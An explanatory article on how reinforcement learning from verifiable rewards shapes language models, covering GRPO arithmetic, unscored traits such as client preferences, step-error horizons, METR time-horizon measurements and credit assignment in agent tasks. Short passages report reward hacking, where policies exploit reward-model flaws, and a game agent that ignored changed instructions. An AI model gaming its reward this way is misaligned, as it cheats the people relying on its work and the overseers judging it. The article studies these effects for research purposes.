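# How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards changes language models beyond task completion

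## What verifiable rewards measure and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on outcomes that a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times. This program, called the verifier, compares each final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy or rate its answers, so developers can run the method on a very large scale. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, call RLVR the key ingredient in the progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming.

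The verifier usually returns a single number for a whole attempt. That number doesn't measure whether the code suits the person who asked for it or how much of that person's time the model took. Training still changes such things, for better or worse, and in simple cases a little arithmetic shows which.

### From prompt to update

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, a term also used loosely for the model itself. In each round of RLVR, the policy samples several responses to a prompt from the training set. The responses differ because the sampling is random. The verifier scores each response, and an optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters. When the model works in a browser, a database or a code repository, the verifier scores a trajectory, which is the full sequence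 of the model's actions and the observations it receives, typically by inspecting the state in which the trajectory ends.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, sets out the standard mathematics behind the update. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a reward $r(x,y)$, training tries to raise the average reward, and the gradient of that average is

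$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward only scales it. A correct response therefore becomes more likely as a whole, with the same weight on the decisive step, the needless detour and the choice of variable names.

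Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token. If the demonstrations respect a client's wishes, the model learns directly to do the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and uses its predictions as rewards. A reward model can respond to tone, tact or layout, but it also makes mistakes. Heavy training tends to produce a policy that exploits those mistakes. This is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. RLVR replaces the reward model with a check that is harder to exploit but covers far fewer qualities of a response.

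The name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. The verifier gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, roughly half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a small function could verify. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that others had already rewarded models for matching the right answer in mathematics. *Tülu 3* applied the method to several skills, as one stage in training a general assistant.

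Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, without demonstrations. Its reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

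Applications have since spread well beyond mathematics. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, covers web search, the operation of graphical interfaces, code generation and systems of several cooperating models. By October 2026, *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) described RLVR as the dominant training recipe for language-model agents. Its main burden, according to the paper, is building tasks that are achievable but hard enough, with checks that resist hacking. For AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, this took five months of human effort. Each further property that a check should cover adds to the work, which partly explains why most checks cover only the outcome.

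### The GRPO objective

RLVR specifies where the reward comes from and leaves open how the optimizer uses it. Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an established algorithm that trains an additional network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. Much later work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the value model, a network often as large as the policy, and compares each response with the others drawn for the same prompt. (*DeepSeekMath* itself took its rewards from a learned reward model, so GRPO is no more tied to verifiers than verifiers are to GRPO.)

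The comparison produces a number called the advantage. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses, let $r_i$ be its reward, $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Then

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The optimizer then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{L_{i,1}+\dots+L_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|},$$

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t},$$

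$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the groups of responses sampled for them.
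- $L_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token, and $J_i$ the average contribution of the tokens in response $i$.
- $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ the $i$-th response and $|o_i|$ its length in tokens. $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the slightly earlier version that generated the responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model from which the policy should not stray too far.
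- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the factor by which the probability of a token has changed since sampling.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range. Once a token in a good response has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, or a token in a bad one less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further on that batch.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

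Training settings vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question with a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.04$, while R1-Zero's training used 16 responses and $\beta=0.001$. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the KL term.

The advantage is positive for responses that beat their group's average and negative for the rest. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all the responses pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues give the probability of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ responses to a task that the model solves with probability $p$. With eight responses and a 5% success rate, this happens in about two-thirds of groups.

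### How an unscored trait moves

Suppose a client wants a script that repairs a data file, and prefers that it use no outside libraries. The verifier runs the script and checks the repaired file, but doesn't check for libraries. The model samples eight responses. Four use no outside libraries, and two of these are correct. The other four use them, and three of these are correct, perhaps because a ready-made library makes the job easier.

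Five of the eight rewards are 1 and three are 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct response therefore has an advantage of $(1-0.625)/0.484=+0.775$, and a wrong one has an advantage of $(0-0.625)/0.484=-1.291$.

| Responses | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the preference | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.775 − 2 × 1.291 = −1.03 |
| Ignore the preference | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.775 − 1 × 1.291 = +1.03 |

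On balance, the update discourages respecting the client's preference and encourages ignoring it equally strongly, even though the reward did not account for the preference. These sums are weights on the sampled responses and do not predict how much the model's behaviour will change, which also depends on the learning rate and on how the parameters behind the eight responses overlap.

Now let three of the four responses in each row be correct. The mean is 0.75, a correct response has an advantage of $+0.577$ and a wrong one $-1.732$, and each row sums to $3\times0.577-1.732=0$. The push has gone. In general, if $n$ responses in a group show some trait, a share $p_T$ of them succeed, and the group as a whole has success rate $p$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

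$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{trait}}A_i=\frac{n\,(p_T-p)}{\sigma}.$$

Training reinforces an unscored trait when responses with the trait succeed more often than the rest, and discourages it when they succeed less often. This depends on the correlation between the trait and success among the model's own attempts at the same prompt, not in the world at large. If all eight scripts import a library, this comparison gives no push toward the client's preference, however useful it might have been.

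Training can also reinforce features by chance. When only one response in eight is correct, its advantage is $+2.65$ against $-0.38$ for each of the others, so training reinforces even its accidental features. Over many prompts, these accidental effects tend to cancel out, leaving the effects of features that consistently correlate with reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning.

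The reward used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no term for language, and the model began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but, in a separate ablation, slightly reduced performance. The drop would make sense if mixing languages had slightly helped the model get answers right, but the underlying model had learned from text in both languages and might have mixed them even if the reward did not favor it.

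A second route does not require correlation within a group. All of a model's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so an update on one kind of prompt can change the responses to a very different kind. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a toy setting in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right digit. When this second stage concentrated on the rare digits, the share of test images that the network could classify correctly in at least one of several tries rose at first and then fell, because its errors on the common digits grew steadily. Those errors grew because the common digits had become scarce in the training data, not because the reward penalised success on them.

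Spillover can also help. *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning only to questions in the style of two English mathematics collections, and scores rose on every benchmark it reports, including the Chinese ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use spillover deliberately. They built realistic situations for training traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, to find out whether the good behaviour would carry over to tasks outside the training data.

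In *Tülu 3*, the RLVR stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was among the training targets, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The model's average over six safety tests, which were not a target, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That average also fell slightly in the 70-billion-parameter model but rose from 85.5 to 86.7 in the 405-billion-parameter model. The safety changes have no consistent direction, and shifts of a point or two in a single selected checkpoint may be noise.

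The verifier scores attempts one at a time, so the reward doesn't measure the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, using up to thousands of attempts per question. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, one trained model, ProRL, answered 96% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts, both models reached 100%. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

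### What it takes to attribute a change to the reward

An outcome check does not directly score three abilities that matter a great deal in long tasks done for someone else. Sequential performance is carrying out many steps in a row without an error that ruins the result. Dependency tracking is knowing which steps need the results of earlier ones. Preference adaptation is finding out what a particular stakeholder (a person the work is done for) wants, acting on it, and adjusting when it changes.

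The arithmetic above suggests that sequential performance, dependencies and preferences should correlate with reward to different degrees. Sequential performance should correlate well, because a fatal mistake in a long task usually makes the final check fail. The correlation is less certain for dependencies, because a model can sometimes guess the result of a step it skipped, and some checks accept the parts of a task in any order. For preferences, the correlation can be positive or negative, and for many tasks it may be close to zero. Only experiments can show whether these expectations hold.

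Comparisons of finished models are the easiest experiments to run, but they provide the weakest evidence about the effects of RLVR. For example, one study of workflow management compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which may differ in their pre-training data, size, demonstrations, human-feedback training and time spent reasoning, as well as in reinforcement learning. If one model serves a stakeholder better, any or several of these differences could be the cause. The comparison is still useful for choosing a model, but it cannot isolate the effect of RLVR.

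An ablation changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. For example, researchers can train the same model once on the task reward alone and once with added terms for the user's effort and preferences. Wu and colleagues used a similar control when they trained one starting model on one set of mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a benchmark of technical problems, DAPO scored higher on the first attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts, 66.9% to 55.2%. Neither the starting model nor the choice of training problems can explain the reversal.

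Comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after its RLVR stage, as the *Tülu 3* figures do, rules out most rival explanations for a change because both checkpoints share a starting point. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) runs a test of this kind on the checkpoints published by the developers of Olmo 3, another open model. But the RLVR stage adds new prompts and extra training along with the new reward. Training with random rewards can help separate these effects. It keeps the procedure the same but removes the link between reward and correctness, so any gain that remains cannot have come from the verifier's checks.

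Even when RLVR clearly caused a gain, the headline score may not show which ability improved. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching, whose accuracy had risen by up to 32 points under reinforcement learning. He split the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. He then assigned each role to either the trained or the untrained version of the model and tested all 16 combinations. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already formatted their answers well, while smaller base models gained through reasoning and the decision to search working together.

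## How many steps a model can carry out without error

In a long task, a check on the final result indirectly rewards reliability at every step that could spoil it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and a single mistake ruins the result. A task of $H$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, the number of steps that the model can complete at that rate:

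$$p^H=s\quad\Rightarrow\quad H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $s=0.5$, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

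If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its 50% horizon is the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error. When $p$ is close to 1, this horizon is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that the horizon can keep growing exponentially even as gains in single-step accuracy shrink. A benchmark of short questions would barely show an improvement from 99% to 99.9%.

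The same arithmetic suggests why RLVR might improve sequential performance. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lifts the success rate on a 69-step task from 50% to 71%, so the reward strongly favours steadier attempts. On much longer tasks, successes become too rare to provide much signal. At 99% per step, a 693-step task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and more than 99% of GRPO groups of eight would contain no success. Developers can respond by gradually lengthening training tasks or rewarding intermediate steps.

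The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Self-correction would make the true horizon longer than the formula predicts, while accuracy that falls during the task would make it shorter. If accuracy does fall, gains in single-step accuracy may not compound as the table suggests.

### A task with the plan supplied

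A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some piece of knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies the plan and the knowledge, so that only mistakes in carrying out the plan remain. The prompt provides the knowledge in a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn provides the plan by naming one or more of the words, and the model must add their values to a running total and report it. In one example, the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct total is 57. The next turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39.

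Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. Each turn contained one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. Reaching it by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% or less, so the model's accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

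Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Broken formatting, which Sinha and colleagues count as an error, affected around a tenth of the samples and explains only part of the decline in accuracy. When they tested the components separately, accuracy at looking up a value and at adding two numbers stayed nearly perfect over many turns. Accuracy slowly declined when the model had to add each new number to its own previous total, which suggests that the model struggles to keep track of the total.

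### Errors that breed errors

Models often get worse as their input gets longer, so the growing context alone could explain the decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model becoming more likely to err when its context contains its own errors.

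Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from context, and in this experiment size did not help. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but all three got worse as the number of injected errors increased.

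Self-conditioning may also matter outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of them on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These are subjective readings of failed attempts, so they are weak evidence of how often the effect causes a failure.

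### Does reinforcement learning remove the effect?

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each answer. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the context toward succeeding at the task. Or the conversation format may be the cause, because it deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh.

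Their other experiments help narrow this down. "Chain of thought" in the table means reasoning that a model writes because it is prompted to.

| Model and mode | Reasoning from earlier turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | none | self-conditioning |
| Gemma3, chain of thought | kept | self-conditioning |
| Gemma3, chain of thought | deleted | the model stops reasoning |
| Qwen3, thinking on | deleted | no self-conditioning |
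| Qwen3, thinking on | kept | not tested |

The Qwen3 rows show that the same models self-condition with thinking switched off, so training did not make them immune in general, as the simplest reinforcement-learning explanation would predict. The Gemma3 rows show that written reasoning isn't enough to prevent self-conditioning either, at least when the old reasoning stays in the context.

Removing history also helps models that don't think. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only the most recent turns, it kept going for much longer, and smaller windows worked better. Thinking models differ slightly, because their earlier answers stay in the context and only the reasoning is removed. A small window also shortens the input, which could itself help, and it only suits tasks in which old turns no longer matter. Still, the result shows that changing the context can reduce the problem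 without training.

Reinforcement learning might also contribute indirectly. When its earlier reasoning was removed from the context, Gemma3 copied the format of the remaining history and stopped reasoning. Qwen3 kept reasoning, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to its training. If so, RLVR taught Qwen3 a habit that makes it safe to delete old reasoning. The missing row of the table would help test this, but a stronger test would compare checkpoints from before and after the RLVR stage, with the same rules for what stays in the context. The current evidence links the immunity to training, written reasoning and deleted history in combination, so how much RLVR contributes is unknown.

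Gemma3 at first did better when the prompt told it to verify its previous total, but the extra text filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with the same instruction, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

### Steps within a single turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With written reasoning, the leading models of 2025 ranged from 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,176 for GPT-5, with Grok 4 at 384 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 432.

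If the formula held, GPT-5 would have had a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteen-fold difference in horizon. Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 sequences per frontier model. "Steps" is also a loose term here, because a list of numbers can be added in any order. They therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and thinking helped substantially, as it had in the first test.

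The closest comparison for judging the effect of reinforcement learning is between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its thinking counterpart, could carry out more than 100. But R1 could also write out its reasoning, and chain-of-thought prompting lets models without R1's training carry out more steps too, so the gap overstates what the training contributed.

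### Horizons in human time

The steps in real projects vary in size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate comes from a logistic curve fitted to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works alone.

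METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a suite expanded to 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports the later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
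| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and often relies on guesses about how long people take to do them. Of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

During 2026, models became too capable for the suite to measure reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one demanding exercise in speeding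 up model training and on information from Anthropic, the developer.

METR then revised its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models' judgment lags behind these capabilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

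### What longer horizons show about RLVR

METR's data suggest that much of a model's time horizon depends on which tasks it can do at all, so a 12-hour horizon is not good evidence of very reliable steps. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips had caused the failures, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. With six runs per task, METR's usual number, the model would have succeeded every time on only a few percent of them. RLVR could therefore lengthen the horizon by teaching a model new methods, without making its steps more reliable.

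The timing of the trend is some circumstantial evidence that RLVR helped lengthen the horizon. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning by then, but the post found no very large jump. Developers had also trained bigger models, so the moderate acceleration has more than one possible cause.

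Part of the acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when training for reasoning was also taking off, so some of the acceleration that appears to come from the training could come from the scale instead.

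The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend, as the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its task suite. Uncertainty about human completion times affects the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed doubling times by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve an individual model's time horizon.

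A more basic limitation is that METR built the suite from self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can check. RLVR works best on such tasks, so gains on the suite may overstate gains elsewhere. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole rather than with an algorithm.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He compared horizons at 80% success with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For matched models, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he inferred the horizons from a broader capability index instead of using METR's measurements of those models. An 80% horizon also cannot distinguish a weak model from a bad set of tasks, because any model's horizon is zero if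 more than a fifth of requests at every length are impossible. Similarly, METR (2026) notes that a 2% share of broken tasks in its own suite would reduce every model's 99% horizon to zero.

Some of the remaining failures come from misjudging what the work is for, which better arithmetic over thousands of steps would not fix. METR tested Mythos 5 in June and found that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

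## Giving credit to individual steps in interactive tasks

In an interactive task, a model may take dozens of actions before the verifier returns a reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives the typical length as 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a model call and a response from the environment. The credit-assignment problem is working out how much each action contributed to the final reward.

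For example, an agent has to refund a customer's latest order, and a program checks the accounts at the end. One attempt goes like this:

1. The agent opens the customer's record.
2. It reads a help page about printers.
3. It finds the latest order.
4. It mistypes the order number and refunds the wrong order.
5. It reverses that refund.
6. It refunds the right order.

This attempt passes the check. If two of the eight attempts in the group pass, GRPO gives every token in this attempt an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens that opened the printer page and refunded the wrong order. A failed attempt that handled steps 1 and 3 perfectly gets −0.58 for every token.

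The printer page doesn't affect success, so over many attempts its credit should average near zero. But this takes many attempts, and longer trajectories add more noise. Averaging also doesn't remove the habit, because an outcome reward doesn't penalize a useless step that does no harm.

### The same credit for every step

StarPO, introduced in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extends GRPO from single responses to whole trajectories. It replaces the reward for a response with the total reward of a trajectory, so every step gets the same credit. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three simple games and on WebShop, with at most five turns per attempt. In the games, performance often improved and then collapsed. The models' responses became repetitive, which Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap, and attempts at the same task began to earn nearly identical rewards. In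 one run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of the prompts with the most varied outcomes prevented the collapse.

The models also reasoned less. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, and some highly rewarded attempts contained reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse, delayed reward doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. However, reasoning also shrank from 66 tokens to 18 in a single-turn game, so delay can't be the whole explanation.

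Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, treat each step as a separate training example, with only the current state in the prompt. Every step in an attempt still gets the same credit, because they sum the environment's rewards and the formatting penalties over the whole attempt and normalize the total within the group of attempts.

Dilkes and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two games, with eight separate runs per game. On Frozen Lake, its average score rose from −0.16 to 0.57, above the 0.38 of a 72-billion-parameter model without this training. Only invalid moves can push a Frozen Lake score below zero, so part of the gain came from learning to give valid moves. On Snake, the average rose from −2.61 to −1.49, but the runs differed widely and the best one reached 0.45. They suspect that insufficient exploration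 and imprecise credit assignment explain the Snake results.

The best Snake model also did worse than the untrained model when the prompt said the apples were poisonous. Training had rewarded eating apples, and the model kept eating them despite the changed instructions.

### Partial credit and a critic

If every attempt in a group fails, a pass/fail reward gives no signal, however cleverly the optimizer divides the credit. Liu and colleagues therefore reward failed attempts for the share of subtasks they complete. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly $k$ of $K$ subtasks. A group of $G$ failed attempts then provides no signal with probability

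$$q_0^G+q_1^G+\dots+q_K^G.$$

If failed attempts are equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that all eight failed attempts in a group complete the same number is less than 0.05%. In experiments on AppWorld, adding subtasks raised success from 45.8% to 59.7% and helped most on the most complex tasks. But the model that generated the training tasks also began to generate different tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

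Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, combined partial credit with a critic, another name for the value model that PPO uses and GRPO drops. T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model from Tencent that works in a Linux terminal. Each task has a verifier that checks several assertions about the result, and the reward is

$$r=\frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass. Ten out of 20 therefore earn 0.5, while two out of four earn 0.1. Yang and colleagues chose a count over a percentage because they had designed harder tasks to have more assertions. But the median task has only four, so solving it completely earns 0.2, less than passing five assertions on a larger task and failing the rest.

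The reward arrives on the final token. With T1's settings, the advantage of a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ at that point:

$$A_t=r-V(s_t).$$

Another common setting uses only the change in the prediction, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. The table applies both settings to the refund example, with invented predictions and a reward of 1 for success. At the last step, the reward replaces the next prediction.

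| Step | Prediction before the step | GRPO | Reward minus prediction | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open record | 0.25 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| 2. Read printer page | 0.35 | +1.73 | +0.65 | 0 |
| 3. Find order | 0.35 | +1.73 | +0.65 | +0.25 |
| 4. Refund wrong order | 0.60 | +1.73 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 5. Reverse refund | 0.20 | +1.73 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| 6. Refund right order | 0.60 | +1.73 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

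T1's method still gives positive credit to the wrong refund in this attempt. Over all attempts that make the same mistake, the credit would average −0.40, because only 20% of them recover. The last column shows the mistake immediately, but any error in the critic's predictions directly affects the training signal.

The critic also needs its own training. Without a warm-up, its early predictions were so poor that subtracting them added noise. After one epoch of warm-up, its predictions accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in returns. In earlier tests on a smaller model, though, improving the critic didn't raise the reward.

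T1 scored 27.9% on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) awards credit for each completed subtask, so this score is not a pass rate. Terminal-Bench 2.1 counts only full solutions.

| Model | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.9% | 43.8% |
| Base model after pass/fail RL | 20.3% | 47.2% |
| Supervised checkpoint | 23.6% | 49.4% |
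| T1 (supervised, then partial-credit RL) | 27.9% | 64.0% |

On the long-horizon benchmark, supervised training contributed 4.7 of the 9 points gained and reinforcement learning contributed 4.3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, reinforcement learning contributed 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained, so rewarding partial solutions led to more complete ones.

It is unclear how much of this came from partial credit. The pass/fail run started from the base model and used different tasks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiment that changed only the reward. The evidence for the critic is also weak. A GRPO run with the same partial-credit reward solved 46 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 steps, while T1 solved about 50 after 10 steps. Repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint can differ by almost as much.

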